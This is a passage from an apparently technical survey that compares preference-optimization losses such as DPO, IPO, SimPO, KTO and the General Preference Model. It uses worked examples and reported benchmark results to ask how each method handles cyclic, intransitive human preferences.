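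Sampling still affects the size of IPO's gaps in strongly transitive tables. Chen and colleagues prove that shifting μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses if the better one's advantage is concentrated against strong opponents, meaning that for every m, its average over the top m opponents is at least as large as its average over all opponents. In the Bradley–Terry table from the previous section, A and B meet this condition because A's advantage over B is smallest against C. The gap in their average win rates is 0.25 under even sampling and approaches 0.30 as C disappears from the data. B and C fail the condition because B's advantage over C is smallest against A, so drawing A more often narrows their gap.

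IPO does respond in the right direction when a single comparison changes. If people's preference for y over y′ increases by δ and nothing else changes, the average win rate of y rises relative to that of y′ by δ times their combined share of the draws. Chen and colleagues call this property pairwise monotonicity. It doesn't guarantee that the preferred response ends up with the higher average win rate.

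### The test with four responses

Azar and colleagues compare DPO and IPO on cyclic preferences only in the four-response experiment mentioned in the previous section. The table below lists their published preference probabilities, with each row's average added in the last column.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
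| Second | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO picked the fourth response, which is a Condorcet winner, and DPO picked the first.

Under even sampling, an exact DPO fit would also pick the fourth response, with a score about 0.85 higher than the first's. With the even reference policy that the experiment used, exact optimization at β = 0.1 gives these policies:

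| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 11.7% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 78.3% |
| DPO | 0.02% | about 0% | about 0% | 99.98% |

The paper also reports that IPO moves closer to the reference policy as regularization becomes stronger, while DPO does not. The reported DPO behavior does not match the exact DPO optimum either. Every probability in the table is strictly between 0 and 1, so the optimal scores are finite and a larger β shrinks the log-ratios. At β = 10, DPO would produce the fourth response 27% of the time, close to the reference policy's 25%.

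The preprint does not resolve the mismatch, because the four-response test appears only in the conference version. Azar and colleagues posted the preprint in October 2023 and last revised it on November 22, 2023. In the conference version, they do not specify how they sampled the pairs for the experiment, and they report in the checklist that they did not provide source code. The cause of the mismatch is therefore unknown.

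## Other losses built on the same score: hinge, ties, KTO and SimPO

DPO and IPO apply different losses to the same quantity, the gap between two log-ratios. Later methods change the loss, the formula for the score, the kind of label, or the model of how people choose. The methods below still give each response one score of its own, so none of them can represent a cycle. But cyclic data affects them differently, and some end up with a very different policy from DPO's.

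### One family of losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference learning as classification, where the model predicts which of two responses won. Let g be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. Every loss in the paper's family has the form E[ f(g) ], where f slopes downwards at zero, so training starts by favoring the winner. The logistic loss gives DPO, and a squared error gives IPO. The hinge function max(0, 1 − g) gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which stops widening the gap once g reaches 1.

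With only two responses, the choice of f determines how large a gap a given preference produces:

| Loss | f(g) | Best gap if 60% agree | If 80% agree | If 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−g)) | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Squared (IPO) | (g − ½)² | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − g) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−g) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (g − 1)², which amounts to doubling β. They also show that any smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO while the policy is close to the reference. For small g, the logistic loss is approximately (g − 2)²/8 plus a constant, so DPO initially behaves like IPO with a quarter of the β. The same factor of four separated the two methods' log-ratio gaps earlier.

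The family assumes nothing about the preference table. *Cal-DPO* (2024) counts this as a potential advantage of SLiC and IPO over DPO, since neither requires preferences to follow Bradley–Terry. But Tang and colleagues point out that maximizing a reward already treats each response as "a single scalar", and that in general one should train a model that takes both responses as input. They also note that the best scores have explicit formulas only in a few special cases, such as the logistic loss when Bradley–Terry holds and the squared loss for any table. SLiC can therefore run on any preferences, but it has no guarantee like IPO's about average win rates.

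Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue against relying on Bradley–Terry for a different reason. They say a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so other ways of fitting scores may work as well. Their argument doesn't need the logistic formula, but it still assumes a true reward that determines the right order. Any method that predicts preferences with an increasing function of the score gap makes transitive predictions, because the response with the higher score is always the favorite.

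### Equal scores on a symmetric cycle

In the cycle example with even sampling, no scores give a lower average loss than equal scores, for any convex f. Suppose A, B and C have scores a, b and c. Each response beats the next with the same probability, and all pairs are equally common, so moving the scores one place around the cycle leaves the average loss unchanged. The assignments (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a) therefore have the same loss. Averaging them gives every response the score (a + b + c)/3. Because the loss is convex in the scores, the loss at this average is no higher than the loss the three assignments share.

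The argument holds for a cycle of any strength and for longer cycles with the same symmetry. Equal implicit rewards mean that the policy equals the reference policy. For a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic or squared loss, every other policy has a higher loss.

The hinge loss is convex but not strictly so, and it has many solutions here. If the gap g between A and B is between −1 and 1, the average loss on their comparison is

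0.8(1 − g) + 0.2(1 + g) = 1 − 0.6g.

The three score gaps around the loop add up to zero, so the average loss is 1 for any scores that differ by at most 1. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that makes all responses equally likely, scores of 1, 0 and 0 make the policy produce A 99.99% of the time, at the same loss as the reference policy. SLiC's result on this data can therefore depend on chance details of training, such as label order.

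The loss also affects the order of the scores when there is no cycle. In the modified ranked example, X beats Y with probability 0.6, Y beats Z with 0.99 and X beats Z with 0.7. Under even sampling, DPO and IPO both put Y first, while the hinge loss gives X and Y equal scores and puts Z one unit below them. Raising X further would lower the hinge loss on X against Y by 0.2 per unit but raise it on X against Z by 0.3 per unit, because that gap is already 1. Other losses on the same score therefore need not rank responses by average win rate, as DPO and IPO do.

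Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^g)², among their convex losses. It always lies between 0 and 1 and is not constant, so it cannot be convex, and the convexity argument does not apply to it. Equal scores still minimize it in the cycle example, but showing this takes a separate calculation.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), calls this family ΨPO. In Azar and colleagues' ΨPO, however, Ψ converts the true probability of winning into a value to maximize, whereas f converts the gap between two learned scores into a loss.

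### Other divergences in place of KL

DPO's implicit reward is a logarithm because the training objective penalizes the KL divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace that penalty with other measures of distance between the policy and the reference. Each measure comes from a convex function φ:

D(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) φ( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

Solving the objective as before gives the implicit reward

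s(y) = β φ′( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

up to a constant that cancels between two responses. For the usual KL divergence, φ′(u) = log u + 1, which gives DPO. For the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, φ′(u) = −1/u and the score is −β π_ref(y)/π(y).

This works only if φ′ is invertible and undefined at zero. Otherwise the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the constant then varies across responses. Total variation fails this condition, and so does the chi-squared divergence unless a KL term is added to it. The KL term adds a logarithm to φ′, which makes φ′ undefined at zero.

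Whichever divergence developers choose, the score is a function of one response's probability ratio. Wang, Jiang and colleagues insert this score into the Bradley–Terry model. An unrestricted policy can produce any set of score gaps under these divergences, so the best-fitting gaps are the same as DPO's, and only the corresponding probabilities change. In the cycle example with μ and the reference policy both at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and β = 0.1, DPO produces C 98% of the time. With the forward KL divergence, the same gaps give A 11%, B 2% and C 87%.

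This matches the change's original purpose of keeping responses diverse. In 2023 experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the usual KL divergence gave the highest accuracy and the least diverse responses, while forward KL gave the lowest accuracy and the most diverse responses.

### SimPO: no reference policy

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy and divides a response's log-probability by its length n(y) in tokens. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, the score and loss are

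s(y) = β log π(y|x) / n(y),
−E[ log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − γ ) ],

where the margin γ is a positive constant. Dividing by length counteracts a bias towards long responses. The score still depends on one response only.

SimPO's loss is a convex function of the score gap, so equal scores are again best for the evenly sampled cycle. Equal scores now mean equal average log-probability per token, which gives a different policy. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses and have 10, 20 and 30 tokens. SimPO's optimum then produces A 54%, B 30% and C 16% of the time, whatever policy training started from. An opponent that always answers C would beat this policy 57% of the time. If the three responses were equally long, SimPO would reach the even mixture, the von Neumann winner, from any starting policy, unlike DPO. It would do so because the data are symmetric and it uses no reference policy,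 since its scores would still predict no preference between A, B and C.

The original SLiC has a similar property. According to *3D-Properties* (2024), it applies the hinge loss to plain log-probabilities and adds a term that trains the model directly on the winning responses. A, B and C win equally often on the evenly sampled cycle, so this term selects the even mixture from the hinge loss's many solutions.

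The margin γ makes the gap larger than the preference alone would. For a single pair on which 80% of people agree, the best gap is 1.39 without a margin and 2.15 with γ = 1. *AMaPO* (2025) describes several methods in terms of their margins, including a version of DPO that sets a separate margin for each pair from the difference between two external reward scores. Even with separate margins, the policy still has only one score per response.

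### KTO: labels for single responses

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. Each response carries a label of good or bad, and Raheja and Pochhi write the loss schematically as

E_good[ w(y) ℓ₊(y) ] + E_bad[ w(y) ℓ₋(y) ],

where w is a weight and the two loss functions differ because, in the prospect theory that inspired the method, people feel losses more than gains. The loss for a response depends on its log-ratio, measured against a reference point that is not specific to that response.

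KTO's training data cannot record a cycle. If developers start from pairs and label each winner good and each loser bad, a response's share of good labels is its win rate over the comparisons it appeared in, but the labels don't record its opponents. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each pair is sampled equally often. Each response is then labeled good half the time. The labels would be the same if the cycle ran the other way or if people were indifferent between all three, so even a model that could represent cycles could not learn one from them.

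This loss of information matters only when the data include comparisons. If users only approve or disapprove of single responses, there is no preference table for KTO to misrepresent.

### Models with a tie outcome

The Bradley–Terry model has no ties, and developers often discard pairs that annotators judge equal. Two studies instead give ties their own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two older statistical models. With g as the implicit reward of y minus that of y′, the Rao–Kupper model sets

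P(y wins) = σ(g − α), P(y′ wins) = σ(−g − α),

and assigns the rest to a tie. The threshold α stands for the smallest difference a judge can notice. The Davidson model makes a tie's probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(y wins) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−g) + 2ν e^(−g/2) ),
P(tie) = 2ν e^(−g/2) · P(y wins),

where ν controls how common ties are. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded outcome, so a win widens the gap and a tie narrows it. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, arrive at the same loss as the Rao–Kupper version, with α = 0.5 where Chen, Yang and colleagues use log 3 ≈ 1.10. On pairs with a winner, α plays the same role as SimPO's margin.

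If ties are set aside, the Davidson model reduces to Bradley–Terry and its loop sums are zero, but the Rao–Kupper model does not reduce in this way. With α = log 3 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, its log-odds of a win over a loss are 1.47 for a gap of 1 and 2.80 for a gap of 2, so the loop sum is 0.14. A model with one score per response can therefore have a non-zero loop sum if it does not use the logistic function to turn score gaps into probabilities. A cycle is still impossible because the response with the higher score is always more likely to win than to lose.

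All these losses are convex in the score gaps, so equal scores minimize each of them on the evenly sampled cycle. The Rao–Kupper model with α = log 3 then represents the conflict between comparisons as indifference, predicting a tie half the time for every pair even though 80% of people have a clear preference in each.

In translation and summarization experiments, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding tied pairs reduced the performance of ordinary DPO but not of the two variants. Guo and colleagues report more accurate preference predictions than DPO's on models of seven and eight billion parameters. Neither study tests intransitive preferences, because both used scalar scores to decide which pairs were tied. Chen, Yang and colleagues took these scores from an automatic translation metric and, for summaries, from DPO's own implicit reward, while Guo and colleagues used quality ratings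 from GPT-4.

### The energy-based preference model

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, a paper published at a conference in 2025, start from a problem that Jiang and colleagues also raised: the data do not determine the scores of responses that nobody compared, so DPO's loss may have no unique minimum. Hong and colleagues instead model the probability that people prefer a response to every other possible response:

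p(y|x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Σ exp( r(x, y′) ),

where the sum runs over all texts y′. The name comes from physics, where −r would be an energy. They prove that the best fit is unique when the log-ratio, multiplied by β, serves as r.

Nobody can compute a sum over all texts, so training uses an approximation called energy preference alignment (EPA). For each prompt, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(y_w)) / ( exp(s(y_w)) + exp(s(y_l)) + Σ exp(s(y_k)) ) ],

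where s is the implicit reward and the y_k are responses written for other prompts. Without these mismatched responses, EPA is exactly DPO. In the earlier worked pair, the implicit rewards were 0.5 and −0.3 and the DPO loss was 0.371. Two mismatched responses with implicit rewards of −1 would raise the loss to 0.640, and training could then reduce it by making them less likely.

EPA thus addresses uncompared responses but not cycles. It still scores each response on its own, and it also assumes that one response is always best. In the cycle example, if people judge the three pairs independently, A beats both B and C with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and B and C each have the same probability of beating the other two. In the remaining 52% of cases, no response beats both others, but the model gives this outcome zero probability.

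### How much the choice of loss matters in practice

In 2024 Tang and colleagues compared losses from their family on a summarization task and found similar performance after tuning β for each. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, June 2025) compared losses using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. DPO reached 41.0%, SLiC 41.7%, IPO 43.1% and the exponential loss 43.5%.

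Their own method, balanced preference optimization, reached 46.7%. That is 5.7 points above DPO and 11.7 above the untrained base model, though the abstract gives 11.7 as the gain over DPO. The method still scores each response separately, but it replaces the gap between the scores with the smaller of two numbers, the winner's implicit reward and a fraction of the loser's with its sign reversed. This keeps the winner from becoming less likely during training.

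We can learn little about intransitive preferences from these differences. Sun and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem and built pairs according to whether the final answer was correct. Correctness is a scalar score, so their data contain no cycles, and a method that could represent cycles would have had no advantage.

In the table below, g is the winner's score minus the loser's.

| Method | Loss | Score of a response | Assumption about the data | Can the score express a cycle? |
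|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−g)) | β × log-ratio | Bradley–Terry | No |
| IPO | (g − ½)² | β × log-ratio | Independent draws from μ | No |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − g), plus a supervised term in the original | β × log-ratio, or log-probability in the original | None stated | No |
| DPO with other divergences | log(1 + e^(−g)) | β φ′(π/π_ref) | Bradley–Terry | No |
| SimPO | log(1 + e^(γ − g)) | β × log-probability per token | Bradley–Terry with a margin | No |
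| KTO | Separate losses for good and bad responses | Log-ratio against a reference point | One label per response | No |
| DPO with ties, Rao–Kupper (also TODO) | −log of the outcome's probability | β × log-ratio | Judges miss differences below a threshold | No |
| DPO with ties, Davidson | −log of the outcome's probability | β × log-ratio | Bradley–Terry among pairs with a winner | No |
| EPA | −log of the winner's share among all candidates | β × log-ratio | One response is preferred to all others | No |

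## Preference models that score pairs instead of single responses

DPO, IPO and their variants score each response separately and predict a comparison from the two scores. A model that scores the pair jointly can represent a cycle. The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues does this for language models, using about as much compute as an ordinary reward model. A policy trained from it still has only one log-ratio per response, so ranking responses by log-ratio cannot produce a cycle.

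### Scoring a pair

Let c(y, y′) be the log-odds that a model predicts for y over y′. Because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one, the only condition on c is

c(y, y′) = −c(y′, y).

Such a function is skew-symmetric. The Bradley–Terry difference s(y) − s(y′) is one example, but skew-symmetry does not require the score of one pair to depend on the score of any other pair. A model can therefore set c(A, B), c(B, C) and c(C, A) all to 1.386 and reproduce the cycle example.

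Scoring pairs is a much older idea than language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Peter Fishburn's work on utility theory in the early 1980s. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a 2010 version for Gaussian processes, a statistical method for learning functions from examples. The tutorial asks why anyone would use a more restrictive model when we do not know whether a person's preferences are transitive. One reason is that a more restrictive model needs less data. After learning that A beats B and B beats C, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C without a label for that pair, while a general skew-symmetric function could predict either outcome.

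The most direct implementation gives a language model both responses at once and trains it to predict the better one. Zhang and colleagues point out two drawbacks. First, the prediction depends on the order of the responses, even if developers shuffle it during training. Scoring both orders and taking half the difference would enforce the sign condition but double the computation. Second, the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of responses. Ten responses form 45 pairs, whereas a reward model needs only ten passes through the network.

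### A vector for each response

GPM reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but it outputs a vector instead of a single number. In the smallest version the vector has two coordinates, (a, b), and the score of a pair is

c(y, y′) = λ ( a b′ − b a′ ),

where λ is a positive scale. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. In matrix terms, a fixed skew-symmetric matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) turns the vector of y by 90 degrees, and the score is λ times the dot product of the result with the vector of y′. Longer vectors consist of several coordinate pairs, each with its own λ, and the model adds up their contributions. Ten responses still need only ten passes, because the 45 comparisons between vectors are simple arithmetic.

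Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the second coordinate is always 1. With vectors (r, 1) and (r′, 1) and λ = 1, the score is r − r′.

If the vectors have length one, c(y, y′) is λ times the sine of the angle from y to y′, measured counterclockwise. Each response then beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Directions on a circle have no first or last, so the model can represent a cycle. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, the angle from each response to the next is 120 degrees, whose sine is 0.866. Setting λ = 1.60 then gives log-odds of 1.386 for all three comparisons. These match the preference table exactly, so the loss is the lowest possible.

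Zhang and colleagues add two components to an existing language model. One produces the vector from the prompt and the response, and the other produces the scales from the prompt alone. They usually normalize the vectors to length one to keep training stable. They also divide the score by 0.1 in the loss, so the example would need a learned scale of 0.16.

With normalization, the two-coordinate version can only approximate Bradley–Terry, because the vectors (r, 1) have different lengths, but the approximation can be close. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, a total scale of 10 gives 0.940 for A over C, where Bradley–Terry requires 0.941. In the ranked example, the vectors (1, 0) for X, (2.09, 0.405) for Y and (0, 2.197) for Z reproduce the log-odds exactly without normalization. With unit vectors in a plane, none of the three log-odds can be larger in size than the other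 two combined, but Y over Z has 4.60 and the others have 0.41 and 2.20. The smallest normalized GPM can therefore represent the cycle example but not the ranked example. A second coordinate pair fixes this, because it can make all the vectors the same length without changing any score.

### What a fixed number of coordinates can hold

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n coordinates can reproduce any preference table for n responses. In each vector, n coordinates identify the response, and the other n store its log-odds against the other responses, divided by two. In practice, they use two to eight coordinates, however many responses there are. With six coordinates, the vectors for 14 responses contain 84 numbers in total, fewer than the 91 independent entries in their preference table.

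Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that two coordinates cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. In the cycle example, the vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so any fourth response's scores against them also add up to zero, and it cannot beat all three. Four coordinates are enough, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other can represent the fourth response's lead. In a test on artificial preferences of this kind, the two-coordinate GPM failed to learn the cycle, while the four-coordinate version learned much of it.

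Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response. Their proof uses a cycle that fits into one pair of coordinates, so it fails when the model has more than one pair. The claim is still true if the model must reproduce the log-odds exactly. Suppose five responses are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two with the same probability. Reproducing these log-odds requires four coordinates, and in four coordinates the five vectors add up to zero, so no sixth response can beat them all. Larger circles give the same result for more coordinates.

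Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary score difference to the GPM score:

c(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + GPM score.

A response with a high enough r then beats every member of a cycle. Huang and colleagues call the two parts transitive and cyclic. In the decomposition they use, the transitive part comes from each response's average log-odds against all responses, including itself, and the cyclic part is the remainder. In the ranked example, these averages are the scores that ΨPO with the log-odds gives under even sampling, and the remainder is 0.93 on each comparison around the loop. So a table with no cycle can have a large cyclic part, and the transitive part can rank Y above X even when most people prefer X. The trained model also does not separate the parts cleanly. The decomposition requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained HRC they averaged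 (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector part may have learned some of the ranking.

### Accuracy on cycles and on ordinary preferences

To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They selected triples of responses in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, then labeled the winner of each pair by the criterion used for that pair. Leaving out one criterion at a time gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same two-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

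Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to the best a scalar score can achieve, although the paper describes the results as similar to random guessing. Any ranking of three responses gets at most two comparisons in a cycle right, so a scalar score's accuracy cannot exceed 66.7% if the test covers all three equally. GPM's result confirms that training can find the cyclic arrangement. It provides little evidence about new prompts, since the test used the training dataset with different pairs, or about how often people have cyclic preferences, since the cycles come from switching criteria between comparisons.

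The evidence on ordinary preferences is mixed. Both papers trained their models on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the best vector size for GPM and HRC.

| | RewardBench: Bradley–Terry | RewardBench: GPM | RewardBench 2: Bradley–Terry | RewardBench 2: GPM | RewardBench 2: HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.85 | 82.29 | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
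| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.56 | 91.90 | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The RewardBench results come from Zhang and colleagues, and the RewardBench 2 results from Huang and colleagues, who retrained all the models themselves.

GPM's 7.44-point lead with Gemma cannot come from representing cycles in the test data. RewardBench compares one better response with one worse response per prompt, and two responses cannot form a cycle, so for any GPM, some scalar score would rank every test pair the same way. Additional coordinates also explain little of the lead. GPM reached 80.33% with two coordinates, and every Gemma variant that Zhang and colleagues tested, with or without normalization and prompt-dependent scales, scored between 80.18% and 82.29%.

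A difference in training could explain more of GPM's advantage. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to tune the divisor in GPM's loss, but the Bradley–Terry loss they state for the cyclic test has no divisor. When Huang and colleagues used a divisor of 0.1 for every model, GPM's advantage nearly disappeared. They also used a different benchmark, in which a model must pick the best of four responses, so their results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues.

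HRC's lead over Bradley–Terry is also small compared with the effect of minor design choices. Removing normalization lowered the Llama version's average by 0.97 points with a two-coordinate vector part but raised it by 0.58 points with a four-coordinate one. Huang and colleagues emphasize the benchmark's Ties category, whose questions have several equally correct answers. The Llama version of HRC scored 74.51% in this category, and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. The published scores in this category are all multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be a single test item.

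### Averaging over opponents

To train a policy from GPM, Zhang and colleagues maximize

E[ c(y, y′) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the policy produces y and the opponent y′ comes from μ. If GPM reproduces the preference table exactly, this is ΨPO with the log-odds as Ψ. As there, each response counts only through its average score,

g(y) = Σ μ(y′) c(y, y′),

so differences between the optimal log-ratios add up to zero around any loop, even when the GPM scores do not.

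GPM's score is linear in the opponent's vector, so averaging the score over opponents is the same as comparing y with the opponents' average vector. In the cycle example with even sampling, that average is zero, so every response has g = 0. The optimal policy is then the reference policy, as with DPO, even though GPM has learned all three preferences.

With μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the average vector is 0.4 times A's vector, because equal shares of A, B and C cancel. The average scores are 0 for A, −0.55 for B and 0.55 for C. If the reference policy is also (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers C 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% for DPO. GPM still correctly predicts that 80% of people prefer B to C.

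A more accurate preference model can lead to a worse ranking. In the ranked example under even sampling, averaging a perfect GPM's scores puts Y first, as ΨPO with the log-odds does, while the less accurate Bradley–Terry fit puts X first. Converting the GPM's scores to probabilities before averaging would also put X first. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), an earlier training method, averages probabilities.

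Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Optimization (GPO), which is unrelated to the family of losses that Tang and colleagues describe, estimates the average from a sample. For each prompt, it draws several responses from the current policy, averages each response's scores against the sample, and trains the policy to raise or lower that response's log-probability in proportion to its average score.

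General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), a method by Umer and colleagues, only postpones the reduction to a single number. It samples eight responses per prompt and, for each coordinate pair, averages each response's scores against the other seven. It then rescales these averages to the same variance and adds them up with GPM's weights to get one training signal per response.

This rescaling can amplify chance differences when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the eight responses in the cycle example are three copies of A, three of B and two of C. A's average is slightly positive and B's slightly negative, only because the sample contains fewer copies of C. Rescaling turns these averages into signals of about 1.15 and −1.15. If the policy produces all three responses equally often, these signals cancel over many prompts but add noise to training.

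GPM does make it possible to recalculate the averages for different opponents without new labels. Its scores correctly rank B first against a policy that almost always answers C, while Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the uneven sample would still rank C above B. This matters when the opponents change during training.

### Results from trained policies

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with SPPO and GPO, using either a Bradley–Terry reward model or GPM to score responses. GPT-4-turbo then compared the trained policies' responses with its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. Each cell lists the Bradley–Terry result first and the GPM result second.

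| Training method and size of preference model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 42.12 / 45.61 | 40.01 / 36.06 | 2136 / 2498 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 40.92 / 41.64 | 42.55 / 39.45 | 1948 / 2385 |
| GPO, 2 billion | 44.20 / 48.25 | 42.21 / 37.74 | 2151 / 2582 |
| GPO, 8 billion | 38.56 / 41.54 | 40.37 / 38.98 | 1969 / 3249 |

In all four settings, GPM gave the higher raw win rate but the lower length-controlled win rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may score thorough answers that address several aspects of a prompt more highly. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that both GPM and the judge rewarded length. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, the policy with the longest responses scored 7.54, below the untrained model's 8.03.

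GPRL produced much better results with shorter responses. Umer and colleagues report that GPRL with an eight-billion-parameter GPM reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, with an average response length of 1600. The same kind of online reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward model reached 41.92%. Their figures for SPPO and GPO are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so these figures are not an independent replication of the earlier experiment.

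Most of this 14.59-point gain appeared only when GPM had more than one coordinate pair. With a single pair, GPRL reached 44.21%, only 2.29 points above the Bradley–Terry run, and with three pairs it reached 56.51%. One pair can represent the cycle example, although Umer and colleagues liken the single-pair version to a Bradley–Terry reward. The gain from extra pairs could come from representing more complicated cycles or from rewarding several qualities at once, which requires no cycles. Rescaling all pairs together instead of separately lowered the result by about four points. Training with three ordinary scalar scores, rescaled and combined in the same way, would help separate the two explanations.

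Huang and colleagues varied the weights of HRC's two parts over three rounds of SPPO-style training. In their best setting, the scalar part had weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the vector part, which represents cycles, had weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.90%, compared with 40.62% when both weights stayed at 1 and 38.66% when the two sets of weights were swapped. They attribute the differences to the benefit of learning general quality before finer distinctions. But the best schedule gave the vector part no weight in the first round and less than half its normal weight afterwards, so the experiment is weak evidence that representing cycles improves the trained policy.

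## Cycles in comparison data and in models' own choices

A model that can represent cycles is useful only if comparison data contain them. In published tests, language-model judges produce cycles in about 1% to 23% of triples, depending on the judge and the counting method, and many of these cycles involve near-ties. Human votes on chatbots depart slightly from Bradley–Terry, but no single cycle stands out. A DPO-trained model that is asked which of two responses is better need not answer transitively, because its implicit reward ranks responses to one prompt, and each such question is a new prompt.

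### Where cycles come from

One person can produce a cycle while applying a sensible rule without error, if the rule judges different pairs on different criteria. Suppose a reader picks the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy ratings differ by at least two points, and otherwise picks the clearer one. A short answer rates 1 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, a medium one 2 and 2, and a long one 3 and 1. The reader prefers short to medium and medium to long, because accuracy differs by only one point in each pair and the shorter answer is clearer. Accuracy differs by two points between short and long, so the reader prefers long to short.

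Pooling can produce a cycle even if every annotator satisfies Bradley–Terry exactly. Dong and colleagues give each annotator separate scores and average the resulting probabilities. Take the three friends from the background section, whose rankings are Thai, pizza, curry; pizza, curry, Thai; and curry, Thai, pizza. Give each friend's first choice a score of 2, the second 1 and the last 0. Two friends rank Thai one place above pizza, so each chooses it with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The other friend ranks pizza first and Thai last, and chooses Thai with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. The average is 0.527, and by symmetry pizza beats curry and curry beats Thai equally often. Larger gaps between the scores make the friends more decisive and the cycle stronger:

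| Gap between neighboring scores | Choice between neighbors, one friend | Each link of the pooled cycle | Loop sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.593 | 1.13 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.667 | 2.08 |

Pooling therefore produces only weak cycles unless individual annotators are very decisive. A cycle also requires the right mix of rankings. If three voters each pick a ranking of three responses at random, their majorities form a cycle 5.6% of the time, and with many voters this approaches 8.8%. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, but with random rankings this also requires many responses. Real annotators agree on much of what makes a response good, which should make cycles rarer than random rankings would.

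*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes another source of non-zero loop sums. It models the log-odds of a comparison as the true difference in value multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default that covers effects such as presentation order. The attention factor is small when the difference is hard to notice, so a nearly even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better for a reason most annotators miss.

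Suppose three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The best answer has log-odds of only 0.4 against each of the others, because its advantages are hard to see, while the middle one has log-odds of 2 against the worst. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the loop sum is 2. Under even sampling, DPO ranks the middle answer first because it has the highest average win rate, 0.594 against 0.566 for the best. The ranked example has the same structure. Without defaults, uneven attention can violate Bradley–Terry but cannot create a cycle, because it cannot reverse a majority. Cycles can arise when the default differs between pairs.

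Attention factors seem to vary between people. Xing reanalyzed a perceptual experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 comparisons with known correct answers, and their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. Because the task was to judge the angle of a bar, the experiment shows only that the elements of his model exist.

### How many cycles noise produces

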